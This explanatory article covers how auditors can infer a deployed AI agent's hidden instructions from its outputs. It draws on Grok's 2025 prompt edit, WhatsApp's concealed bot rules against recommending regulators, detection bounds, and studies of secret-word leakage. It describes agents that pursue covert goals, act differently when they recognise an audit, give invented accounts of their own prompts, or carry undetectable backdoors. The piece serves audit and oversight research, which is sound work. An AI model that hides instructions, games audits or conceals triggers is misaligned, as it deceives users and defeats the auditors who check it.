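# Inferring a Deployed AI Agent's Hidden Instructions from Its Ordinary Outputs

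## What is hidden in a deployed agent and what an auditor can see

Inferring a deployed AI agent's hidden instructions means trying to work out, from the text the agent produces, what its deployer told it to do. A deployed agent is a language model that a company, the deployer, uses to do a job for other people, such as answering customers or replying to posts on a social network. The deployer steers the agent with instructions that users normally don't see. Most of these instructions are routine, such as what tone to use, what the products are called, and which page to link for a refund. Others may serve a purpose that users would object to, such as promoting an opinion or not telling users about a right they have.

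A covert goal is an aim that an agent pursues and conceals. An output-only audit looks for covert goals, or for hidden instructions generally, using only the agent's outputs. The auditor cannot see the agent's instructions, its internal workings or the deployer's records. The problem is hardest when the auditor has only ordinary output, which is what the agent produces in response to requests that any normal user might make, because most of those requests have nothing to do with the hidden aim.

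### The parts of an agent

Every such agent starts from a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The network stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on chosen examples and rewards, so that it follows requests, keeps to a certain manner and refuses some things. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the changes last until someone trains the model again.

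The deployer adds a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that the model processes again with every reply. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The writer Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes" in it, snippets added to fix problems found after release. One instructed Claude to treat Donald Trump as president, a fact its training data was too old to include.

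In many agents, software around the model also searches a store of documents, such as help pages or a customer's file, and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. When the model calls a tool, such as a web search or a database, the results also become part of its input. The model receives all of this text as one long sequence, with markers for who supplied which part. An instruction inside a retrieved help page can steer the reply much as an instruction in the system prompt can.

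A concealed instruction can sit in several places, including some that a reader of the system prompt would miss. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced Nazi references in July 2025, the company traced the fault to "an upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Such code runs before the model answers. One product may also run under many prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website at one point exposed separate instructions for a therapist, a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist. The instructions for the conspiracy theorist were to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world.

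A goal written in a prompt exists as text, so an auditor can in principle recover the words. An employee can insert or delete it in minutes, and it affects only the deployments that use that prompt. A trained goal, such as those researchers plant in models to test auditors, is stored in the weights and is present in every product built on them. An auditor would not find it even in the complete system prompt. As an intermediate method, a developer can amplify parts of the network directly. For Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration that Platformer describes, Anthropic found and amplified the parts that represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought the bridge into answers about how to spend ten dollars.

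Behaviour alone may not show which of these caused it. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering on sensitive subjects, though xAI had given it no official instruction to do so. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, then searched for what the company or Musk had said. A user who noticed the pattern and inferred a secret line in the prompt would have been wrong about the cause.

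### Levels of access

A passive auditor has only outputs that the agent made for other people, such as public replies on a social network or emails. Anyone who can open an account can be an active auditor, who chooses the requests, repeats them, sends them from different accounts and varies one detail at a time. In adversarial questioning, the auditor tries to make the agent recite its prompt or drop its cover by sending requests that no ordinary customer would send. All three approaches count as output-only.

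The deployer's logs can contain the full input behind each reply, including the system prompt, retrieved notes and tool results. An auditor who has these logs can read any instruction given in the prompt, but a goal learned in training would appear in them only through its effects. To look for such a goal, the auditor would want the model's weights, which would let her run the model under any prompt, retrain it, and examine its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

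Outsiders can sometimes get part of this without the deployer's help. If the base model is on sale or free to download, an auditor can run a copy, called a reference model, under instructions she has written and compare its answers with the agent's. Some companies also publish prompts. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to do so for its chat products, but xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, lists a public collection of prompts for Grok.

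A published prompt may not be the one in use, however. xAI's account of the July 2025 episode quoted a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history. He attributed this to a manual updating process and urged the company to automate it. For an auditor, then, a declared prompt is a claim to test against the agent's behaviour.

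### Four questions that need different evidence

Someone who asks whether an agent has hidden instructions may want to know any of four things:

- Has anything changed? Two sets of replies to comparable requests are enough to work on, one from before and one from after. Deciding whether both came from the same hidden configuration is called fingerprinting. It needs no idea of what the configuration is, and a routine model upgrade can set it off as easily as a sinister edit.
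- Does the agent match a known prompt? This calls for a list of candidates and usually a reference model to run them on. The task is attribution, and its weakness is the list: the best match among ten prompts may still be wrong if the deployer uses an eleventh.
- Is there a covert goal? The auditor has to show that the outputs lean steadily towards some end and that the agent conceals it. She also has to meet the activation condition, the circumstance in which the goal affects behaviour. Outside it the agent acts normally, and any number of clean replies proves little.
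- What exactly does the instruction say? The auditor can try to reconstruct the text from the outputs it produced (prompt inversion) or get the agent to state it (prompt extraction). Many different wordings lead to the same behaviour, so the outputs may settle the gist and leave the wording open.

### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

Grok answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025, it began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that white farmers there are the targets of racial extermination, to replies on other subjects. When asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then, with no transition, added a paragraph on farm attacks (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). It did the same when asked for a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start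 Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

Users noticed that afternoon, and CNBC reproduced the replies from several accounts, as NBC DFW (2025) reported. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received the same talking points. She told Newsday (2025) that chatbot answers normally vary, and concluded from the near-identical content that someone had "hard-coded" the response. Late on Thursday, xAI wrote that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

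Outsiders had thus established that something had changed, and which subject it concerned, more than a day before the company spoke. Platformer reports that two computer scientists interviewed by 404 Media also guessed that the change was in the system prompt, because editing it is the way to alter a bot very fast and with no regard for side effects. That was a good inference, but it rested more on the speed and clumsiness of the change than on anything in the replies.

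The wording is much less certain, because xAI's statement did not include it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the verbatim instruction, which Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reprinted. According to this text, Grok was to accept the narrative as real and reflect this in its answers "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain the irrelevant replies. But Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports that Grok also gave a different cause, a fine-tuning update that had given the topic too much weight. This conflicts with xAI's account of an altered prompt. An agent's report on its own instructions is also model output, and a language model can fluently invent one.

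The replies also fit the alleged text imperfectly. In the HBO answer, Grok wrote that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and that it was sceptical of both narratives. Someone who had only the replies would probably have inferred an instruction to raise the subject and give two sides of it. If Tufekci's text is genuine, that inference would be right about the topic but wrong about the required stance.

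### WhatsApp's help pages, October 2026

The second case came to light on 8 October 2026, when Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that browsers never displayed. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), written by Redact's founder, describes the find. Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. In *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, Rijo (2026) calculated that this was 14.7 per cent of the pages. The blocks were near a page element whose name included "LLM", for large language model.

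Most of the instructions were routine, and a few protected users, such as one that forbade the bot from suggesting that they enter a false age. Two stood out. The first covered people who could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. It repeated the waiting periods for automatic deletion, then added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The second applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or litigation. It barred the bot from referring to privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, even if the user had raised them. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) noted that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe informs users of their right to complain to a regulator.

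Redact sells a product to people who want their data deleted, so it had a commercial interest in the story, but others can check its finding. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* that the archived copy of the deletion page from 9 October contains the sentence about regulators and the copy from 18 October does not. WhatsApp did not dispute the text. It told the magazine WIRED for a 19 October report that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, since fixed. A spokesperson added that the company wants its support bots "not to offer legal advice".

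The bug explains why the notes were exposed, but not their content. The wish to avoid legal advice explains part of the content, since a company may reasonably keep a bot from interpreting the GDPR. It explains the ban on recommending a regulator less well, because the privacy policy itself makes that kind of referral. The text was removed from the public pages, but this doesn't establish that the bot stopped receiving it.

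Redact read these instructions but not the chatbot's answers, as The Hacker News stressed. Nobody has shown that the instructions changed any reply, and the case offers no evidence that anyone could have detected them from outside.

### Added and omitted content

Grok's instruction added something to its replies, while WhatsApp's was meant to keep something out. This largely explains why the public discovered Grok's within hours and WhatsApp's only in page source. A reply about baseball is very unlikely to turn to farm attacks without some cause, so two or three such replies are enough to make an ordinary reader suspicious. A reply that leaves out the regulator looks like any other short answer, and a reader can't fault it without already knowing what the bot would have written without the instruction.

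An auditor may need many answers to detect an omission. Suppose that an uninstructed support bot would mention a regulator in one out of five answers to locked-out users. The chance that *n* such answers all lack the mention is then 0.8 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 14. If the normal rate is one in twenty, the auditor needs 59 answers. Only answers to locked-out users count, so a passive auditor who reads support conversations at random, where perhaps one in 500 comes from such a user, would have to read about 7,000 to collect 14. An active auditor can pose as the locked-out user and ask 14 times, but only if she already suspects which subject is missing, and she still needs a reference model or a comparable bot to estimate the normal rate.

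An earlier episode with Grok is a closer comparison because it involves the same company and product. In February 2025, Grok's prompt contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". eWeek reported that a user found it by asking who spread the most disinformation on X and having the bot print the instructions behind its answer. According to Fortune (2025), xAI left Grok's prompts open to users at the time, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. Here too, people discovered an omission by reading the instruction, whereas the addition three months later was obvious from Grok's replies.

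These three incidents are not a random sample, because omissions that nobody discovers are never listed. Grok's addition was also unusually crude. Golbeck thought that whoever made the change had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If it had appeared only when people asked about South Africa, many readers would have taken it for the model's opinion, and an auditor would have had to compare its frequency with a normal rate, as with an omission.

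## How much outputs can reveal in principle

In the support-bot example, a bot with no instruction would mention the regulator in a fifth of its answers, so 14 answers without a mention were enough to cast doubt on the idea that the bot had none. Information theory extends this calculation to any instruction and any kind of reply. The results apply to an ideal auditor who knows the probability of every reply under every instruction she considers, whereas real auditors know less and so need more replies.

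### The agent as a channel

The deployer fixes a hidden instruction *s*, someone sends a request *q*, and the agent produces a reply *y* with probability P(*y* | *s*, *q*). The same request can get different replies because most agents pick each word by a weighted random draw. The auditor sees *q* and *y* and wants to infer *s*. Engineers call such a system a noisy channel, with *s* as the message. Unlike the usual sender, the deployer would prefer that the message not get through.

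The computer scientist Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, used the same model in 2009 for programs that take a secret input and print a public output. Smith writes the probabilities as a table with one row for each secret and one column for each output, and each row adds up to 1. For the support bot and a request from a locked-out user, the table might look like this:

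| Hidden instruction | Reply mentions a regulator | Reply mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Strict ban | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ban, which removes nine mentions in ten | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If all the rows were the same, the replies would reveal nothing about the instruction. Security researchers call this noninterference, and any difference between rows is leakage.

A real reply has far more features than this one, so a full table would have too many columns to write out. An auditor with a reference model can still compute individual entries, because a language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole reply. The calculations below treat replies as independent, given the instruction and the requests, which is reasonable for fresh conversations with an agent that keeps no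 memory between them.

### Four measures of leakage

The likelihood ratio of a reply is its probability under one instruction divided by its probability under another. An answer with no mention of a regulator is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as probable under the strict ban as under no instruction. By Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies her odds by this ratio. If she starts at even odds, one such answer moves her to 5 to 4 in favour of the strict ban, and 14 move her to about 23 to 1. A single mention rules out the strict ban, because its ratio is zero, but only divides the odds of the leaky ban by ten.

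Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, and the average logarithm per reply shows how fast evidence builds up. This average is the KL divergence:

D(A ‖ B) = Σ A(*y*) ln [A(*y*) / B(*y*)]

It gives the mean evidence for A per reply when A is the source, in nats for natural logarithms and in bits for base 2 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the strict ban against no instruction, it is ln 1.25, or 0.223 nats. For the leaky ban, it is 0.153 nats when the ban is the true source and 0.298 nats when there is no instruction. The second figure is larger because an uninstructed bot sometimes mentions a regulator, which is strong evidence against the ban. A bot under the ban rarely does, and each reply without a mention is only weak evidence for the ban.

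Mutual information is the auditor's uncertainty about the instruction before the reply minus her average uncertainty after it, both measured as Shannon entropy. An auditor who thinks the bot is equally likely to have the strict ban or no instruction starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. One reply leaves her with about 0.89 bits on average, so it leaks about 0.11 bits.

Smith objected to mutual information as a measure of risk because a secret can have high entropy and still be easy to guess. For example, suppose a program's secret is a random 64-bit number. The program prints the number if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. It leaks only about 8.2 bits on average, but an observer learns the entire secret one time in eight. A second program always prints the last 9 bits of its secret. It leaks more by the same measure, 9 bits, but an observer has only one chance in 2^55 of guessing the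 rest.

Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much the output raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that chance rises. By this measure the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second leaks 9. For the support bot, one answer raises the auditor's chance of a correct guess from 50 to 60 per cent, a leakage of 0.26 bits. The difference between the measures matters for an agent that occasionally recites its prompt. The leak looks small when averaged over all conversations, but an auditor who has a conversation containing the recital has the whole prompt.

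### How many replies detection takes

Suppose the auditor has two candidates, no instruction (A) and one particular instruction (B). She adds up the log-likelihood ratios of her *n* replies and chooses A if the total reaches a threshold *T*. *Quantum Relative Entropy* (Blue, 2024) gives a short proof of how accurate this test is. If A is the source, the law of large numbers brings the total close to *n*D(A ‖ B), so she can set *T* just below that value and will seldom reject A wrongly. Any set of replies that reaches the threshold is at least e^*T* times less probable under B than under A. The chance that an instructed agent passes as uninstructed is therefore at most e^(−*T*), or roughly e^(−*n*D).

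This result is the Chernoff-Stein lemma, which also states that no other test achieves a faster rate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* gives the resulting rule of thumb that the auditor needs about ln(1/β)/D replies, where β is the share of instructed agents she is willing to miss. With D = 0.05 nats per reply and a miss rate of 1 per cent, that is 4.61/0.05, or about 92 replies. Another 92 would lower the miss rate to one in 10,000. With the roles of A and B swapped, the lemma describes false alarms. For the strict ban, it then gives the earlier result, since e^(−0.223*n*) is the same as 0.8^*n*.

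The figure of 92 is optimistic because the lemma describes long runs of replies and holds the false-alarm rate at some fixed level, which may be high. If each reply contributes a little evidence and the total is roughly normally distributed, an auditor who accepts 5 per cent false alarms and 1 per cent misses needs about 158 replies, and one who wants both rates at 1 per cent needs about 217. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) explains that when both errors matter equally, the number of replies needed depends, up to a constant factor, on the Hellinger divergence rather than the KL divergence. The Hellinger divergence is a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions.

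The value of 0.05 is illustrative, though researchers have measured the leakage of protected numbers and the divergence of a model with a planted loyalty. D depends heavily on the requests. A passive auditor is limited to the average D over whatever people happen to ask, which is tiny if only one support conversation in 500 comes from a locked-out user. An active auditor can choose to send only requests for which she expects D to be large.

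D also depends on how strongly the instruction acts, and for small effects it grows with the square of the shift. Suppose an agent recommends a certain product in 20 per cent of its answers, and a hidden instruction raises this to 40 per cent. By the rule of thumb, an auditor then needs about 50 replies for a 1 per cent miss rate. If the instruction raises the figure only to 22 per cent, the auditor needs about 3,900. An increase of two percentage points may be enough for a deployer with millions of users. An auditor looking for any of a set of suspicious instructions still faces this problem because, as Blue notes, the member of the set closest to normal behaviour determines the rate.

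### Why naming the instruction costs more

If the auditor has to identify the hidden instruction from a list of 2^20 (about a million) equally likely prompts, she starts with 20 bits of uncertainty. Each reply removes, on average, no more than the mutual information between the reply and the prompt. At 0.1 bits per reply, she needs at least about 200 replies.

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) derive a more exact version from Fano's inequality, which links the remaining uncertainty to the chance of error. For *K* candidates, a tolerated error rate ε and *I* bits per reply, the minimum number of replies is ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1)/*I*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 188. The true number will usually be higher because replies overlap in what they reveal, so a tenth answer about refunds, for example, adds little to the first nine.

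Their better-known formula, which sets a minimum of log₂(1/ε)/*I* replies for any kind of secret, fails for yes-or-no secrets. A reply that fully reveals such a secret carries 1 bit, and one such reply is enough, but the formula would still require seven for an auditor who tolerates 1 per cent error. The bound for long lists doesn't have this problem.

The minimum of 200 replies is only about twice the 92 needed for detection because a million prompts is a very short list. If a 100-word instruction carried 5 bits of information per word, it would represent 500 bits, and the minimum would be about 5,000 replies. Many prompts on the list would also have nearly the same effect. Suppose two versions of a ban differ only in whether they cover consumer ombudsmen as well as regulators, and D between them is 0.0005 nats. The auditor could detect either version with 92 replies but would need about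 9,200 to tell which one it was.

Fingerprinting doesn't need the list, because it only tests whether two sets of outputs have the same source. Statisticians have studied a simple analogue with dice. Checking whether a die with *d* faces is fair takes on the order of √*d* rolls, and can be done by counting how often a face comes up more than once. Learning the probability of each face takes on the order of *d* rolls. For a die with a million faces, the fairness check takes roughly a thousand rolls, while learning the probabilities takes roughly a million.

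The number of questions an auditor needs to identify the prompt also depends on which questions she asks. Smith compares a password checker with a binary search. Trying one password at a time divides the possibilities into only *k* + 1 groups after *k* attempts, while asking *k* times whether a secret number is larger than a chosen value can divide them into 2^*k* groups. An auditor who tests complete candidate prompts one after another is like the password guesser. She does better with questions that split the list of candidates, such as whether the agent ever mentions competitors, although she has to repeat each question because the replies are noisy.

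### Prompts with identical outputs

If two prompts lead to the same distribution of replies for every request, D is zero and no one can tell the prompts apart, even from infinitely many replies. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to tests of whether a model has the intended values.

If two prompts produce the same outputs on every request, it matters little that the auditor can't tell them apart. An auditor who can't distinguish "be brief" from "keep it short" has missed nothing that could affect a user. It matters more when two prompts produce the same outputs on the requests she has seen but different outputs on others. For example, WhatsApp's ban on recommending a regulator and a general instruction not to give legal advice could both keep the agent from mentioning a regulator to locked-out users. The outputs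 might differ only when someone asks outright which authority handles complaints. An active auditor can ask that question, but a passive one depends on a customer having asked it.

Different motives can also produce identical outputs. A deployer may instruct an agent to favour a product because the product's maker pays the deployer to do so or because the deployer thinks the product is the best, and the agent's replies may be the same in both cases.

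*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* stresses that an agent can adapt its behaviour to a test, so its own policy helps determine what an evaluator observes. In ordinary statistics, by contrast, the limits of the data don't usually result from anyone's behaviour.

### Goals that are rarely active

A covert goal may affect behaviour only when a request meets its activation condition. If a random request does so with probability *p*, then *n* requests all miss the condition with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is ln 20, or about 3, so the auditor needs about 3/*p* random requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the goal affect behaviour at least once. For a condition that one request in 1,000 meets, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 2,996 requests for a 95 per cent chance and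 4,606 for 99 per cent. If only one request in 10,000 meets the condition, the auditor needs about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* per request, an auditor who sends far fewer than 1/*p* requests will almost always count zero cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a count can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. But it does give an upper limit. After 30,000 replies without the behaviour, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 requests of the kind she sent.

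A single reply is enough to reveal a hidden instruction only if the instruction's effect is conspicuous, as it was in Grok's remarks about farm attacks. If each affected reply provides only 0.05 nats of evidence, an auditor needs 92 of them. If the instruction affects one reply in 10,000, she would have to send about 920,000 random requests to collect that many. She would need even more if she couldn't tell which requests activated the instruction.

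The value of *p* also depends on who is using the system. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its testers seldom drove in snow, while a customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, a bot's ban on mentioning regulators affects few support conversations overall but every conversation with the people it concerns.

Users as a group are more likely than any one user to see a rare behaviour. A service that answers a million requests a day would show a one-in-10,000 behaviour about 100 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts such cases from a smaller test by estimating the probability that each test query elicits a given behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude more queries.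 However, the auditor has to specify the behaviour in advance, and the forecast relies on some queries coming closer to eliciting it than others. There is probably no such gradation for a goal that switches on abruptly.

An active auditor can search for the condition instead of waiting for it, but she has no guarantee of finding it. Srivastava constructs a model in which a random mathematical rule scatters triggers over all possible requests, so every request has the same chance *p* of hitting one, however the auditor chooses it. If *p* is one in 10,000, her chance of hitting a trigger with 1,000 requests is at most 10 per cent. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a related earlier finding that no black-box strategy does better than uniform random sampling when the class of possible models is flexible enough.

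Both results concern the worst case, and Srivastava notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Randomly scattered triggers are of little use to a deployer who wants to keep customers away from regulators, because the instruction has to apply when customers have complaints. An auditor can guess that complaints are the trigger.

### Agents that recognise an audit

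So far, the auditor and the customers have received replies from the same distribution. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that instead shows its users one model and the auditor another. Meta reportedly did something similar with scam advertisements in Japan. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), the company monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators typed into its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found.

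Godinot and colleagues also calculate how few answers a company needs to change to hide a disparity from a fairness auditor. In their setting, the auditor compares a yes-or-no decision system's approval rates for two groups. With 200 people in each group, changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing two of the 400 answers is enough to hide one percentage point of disparity.

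The auditor can include canaries, which are queries whose true answers she already knows, for instance from the public version of the product. If the company alters *m* of *n* answers and fails to recognise each of *k* canaries with probability *r*, she catches the manipulation with probability 1 − (1 − *rm*/*n*)^*k*. If the company alters two of 400 answers and never recognises a canary (*r* = 1), she has a chance of just under 10 per cent with 20 canaries and 39 per cent with 100.

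As a remedy, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a much larger set of questions. The company answers them all, and the auditor fetches only the answers she wants using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps a server from learning which items someone retrieves. Because the company doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more of them to be safe, which makes the canaries effective.

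This requires a regulator with the power to impose the procedure. An outsider who audits a chat agent can only send requests from ordinary accounts and write them the way customers do. Knowing what honest answers look like may also help her. But according to *Fairness Auditing*, earlier work found that this knowledge protects an auditor only under certain conditions and fails if the company has it too.

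An agent with a hidden instruction can avoid detection more easily than the company in the fairness audit can. If it recognises the test, it can ignore the instruction until the test is over, without having to work out which answers to alter.

### Backdoors that efficient testing cannot find

Some hidden behaviour escapes any feasible amount of testing, even by an auditor who chooses every request. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for backdoors, mechanisms that let the holder of a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm could then sell applicants a service that tells them how to change the last digits of the requested amount to get the loan.

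The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. If they do, then for every training procedure a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version that is black-box undetectable, which means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one by querying it without looking inside. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

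The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public one. The trainer adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component determines the output. Otherwise, the original model answers. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the modified model differs from the original. Seeing other people's inputs with valid signatures doesn't help her make new ones.

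The formal proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The same idea should carry over to language models, because a request has room for a signature and a neural network can check it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to language models, and to networks that the trainer has scrambled so that even an auditor with the weights can't find the backdoor. Provably secure steganography also exists, so a model could in principle hide messages in text that only someone with the key could tell from ordinary text.

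The theorem concerns behaviour that a key-holder switches on, which limits its bearing on covert goals. Ordinary customers do not put valid signatures in their messages, so a goal that is supposed to work on them needs a condition that they can meet without a key. An auditor can then meet it too, by sending about 3/*p* random requests, where *p* is the probability that a random request meets the condition.

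To get the cryptographic guarantee, an attacker has to tamper with the weights or with the randomness used in training, because slipping examples into the training data is not enough. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the trigger rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. Kaneko's defender, however, has the model's weights and a supply of known triggers, which an output-only auditor lacks.

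A deployer who only writes the prompt can't add a signature check to the weights, but the other limits still apply in full. The prompt may be indistinguishable from an innocent one on the requests tested, the condition that triggers its hidden instruction may be rare, and the agent may recognise an audit. The prompt can also set a password by telling the agent to behave differently when a message includes a certain long random string. Testers would practically never guess the string, though anyone who read the prompt or a triggered conversation could reuse it.

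A deployer can treat some people differently simply by having the software around the model add an instruction only for certain accounts, such as those in one country or those of customers who have filed a complaint. An auditor whose accounts fall outside that group will see only replies produced without the instruction, however many she collects. She could detect the instruction only from replies that members of the group received.

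## Secret words that shape unrelated stories

A language model computes each new word from everything in its input, so a word in the prompt can affect choices it has no logical connection to. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) named this effect semantic leakage. Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver".

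The researchers measured the effect by comparing pairs of prompts. The test prompt contains a concept, such as koalas in "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and the control prompt leaves it out. A separate program scores how close in meaning each completion is to the concept. A pair scores 1 if the test completion is closer, 0 if the control completion is closer, and one half if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average over all pairs, and it is 50 per cent if the concept has no influence. With 109 test prompts, all 13 models scored above 50 per cent on each of three similarity measures, and GPT-4o scored between 70 and 85 per cent. The effect also appeared in longer texts. For example, GPT-4o set a story about a child named Coral in a seaside town and filled it with shells, crabs and dolphins.

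A concept can leak into what a model writes about one person even when the prompt attaches it to another. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still scored well above 50 per cent, and four leaked more than when both sentences concerned the same person. Leakage therefore doesn't require the model to build a coherent picture of one person from the few facts it has. The concept only has to be present in the input, which matters for audits because a system prompt rarely concerns the people or things in a user's request.

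### A secret word and a guesser

The models in those tests had no instructions to hide anything. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word in its system prompt, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and then asked for a short story. They used 15 words, including objects such as "violin", abstractions such as "patience" and neutral words such as "invoice". A guesser, by default the same model in a fresh conversation, then read two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent. In a harder test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

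In another condition of the experiment, the writer received a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or word choice that someone could associate with the secret word.

| Model | Right story picked, order not to reveal | Right story picked, order to avoid associations | Word named, order not to reveal (of 30 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 |
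| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 |

No story contained its secret word, but some came very close to naming it. For "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the guesser got the word on the first attempt. For "cactus", it wrote about a woman driving through sun-scorched land to a greenhouse of succulents, and the guesser needed nine attempts. A human reader could probably have guessed both words, although Holtzman and West did not formally test this with people.

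Ordering the models not to reveal the word helped most of them hide it. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser picked the right story 97 to 100 per cent of the time for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. The order lowered that rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for the first three and by 57 for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the rate was 78 per cent with or without the order.

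### Avoidance that gives the word away

Under the stronger order, most scores fell far below chance. When Opus 4.6 had to hide the word "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall, drives at over ninety and smashes a desk to pieces. The guesser looks for the story that better fits "patience". The model had no reason to avoid patience in the other story, which it wrote to avoid a different word, so that story would usually seem the better fit and the guesser picked wrong more than half the time.

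A guesser who is wrong 91 per cent of the time is as useful as one who is right 91 per cent of the time, if the auditor knows to reverse the answers. When both answers are equally likely beforehand and the guesser is right with probability *p*, each guess gives 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information. Llama's 79 per cent gives about 0.26 bits. GPT-5.4's 9 per cent, under the order to avoid all associations, gives about 0.57 bits, compared with 0.02 under the milder order, so the stricter order made its stories much more informative. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found a related effect in which protected numbers leaked more when the secrecy instructions were more forceful.

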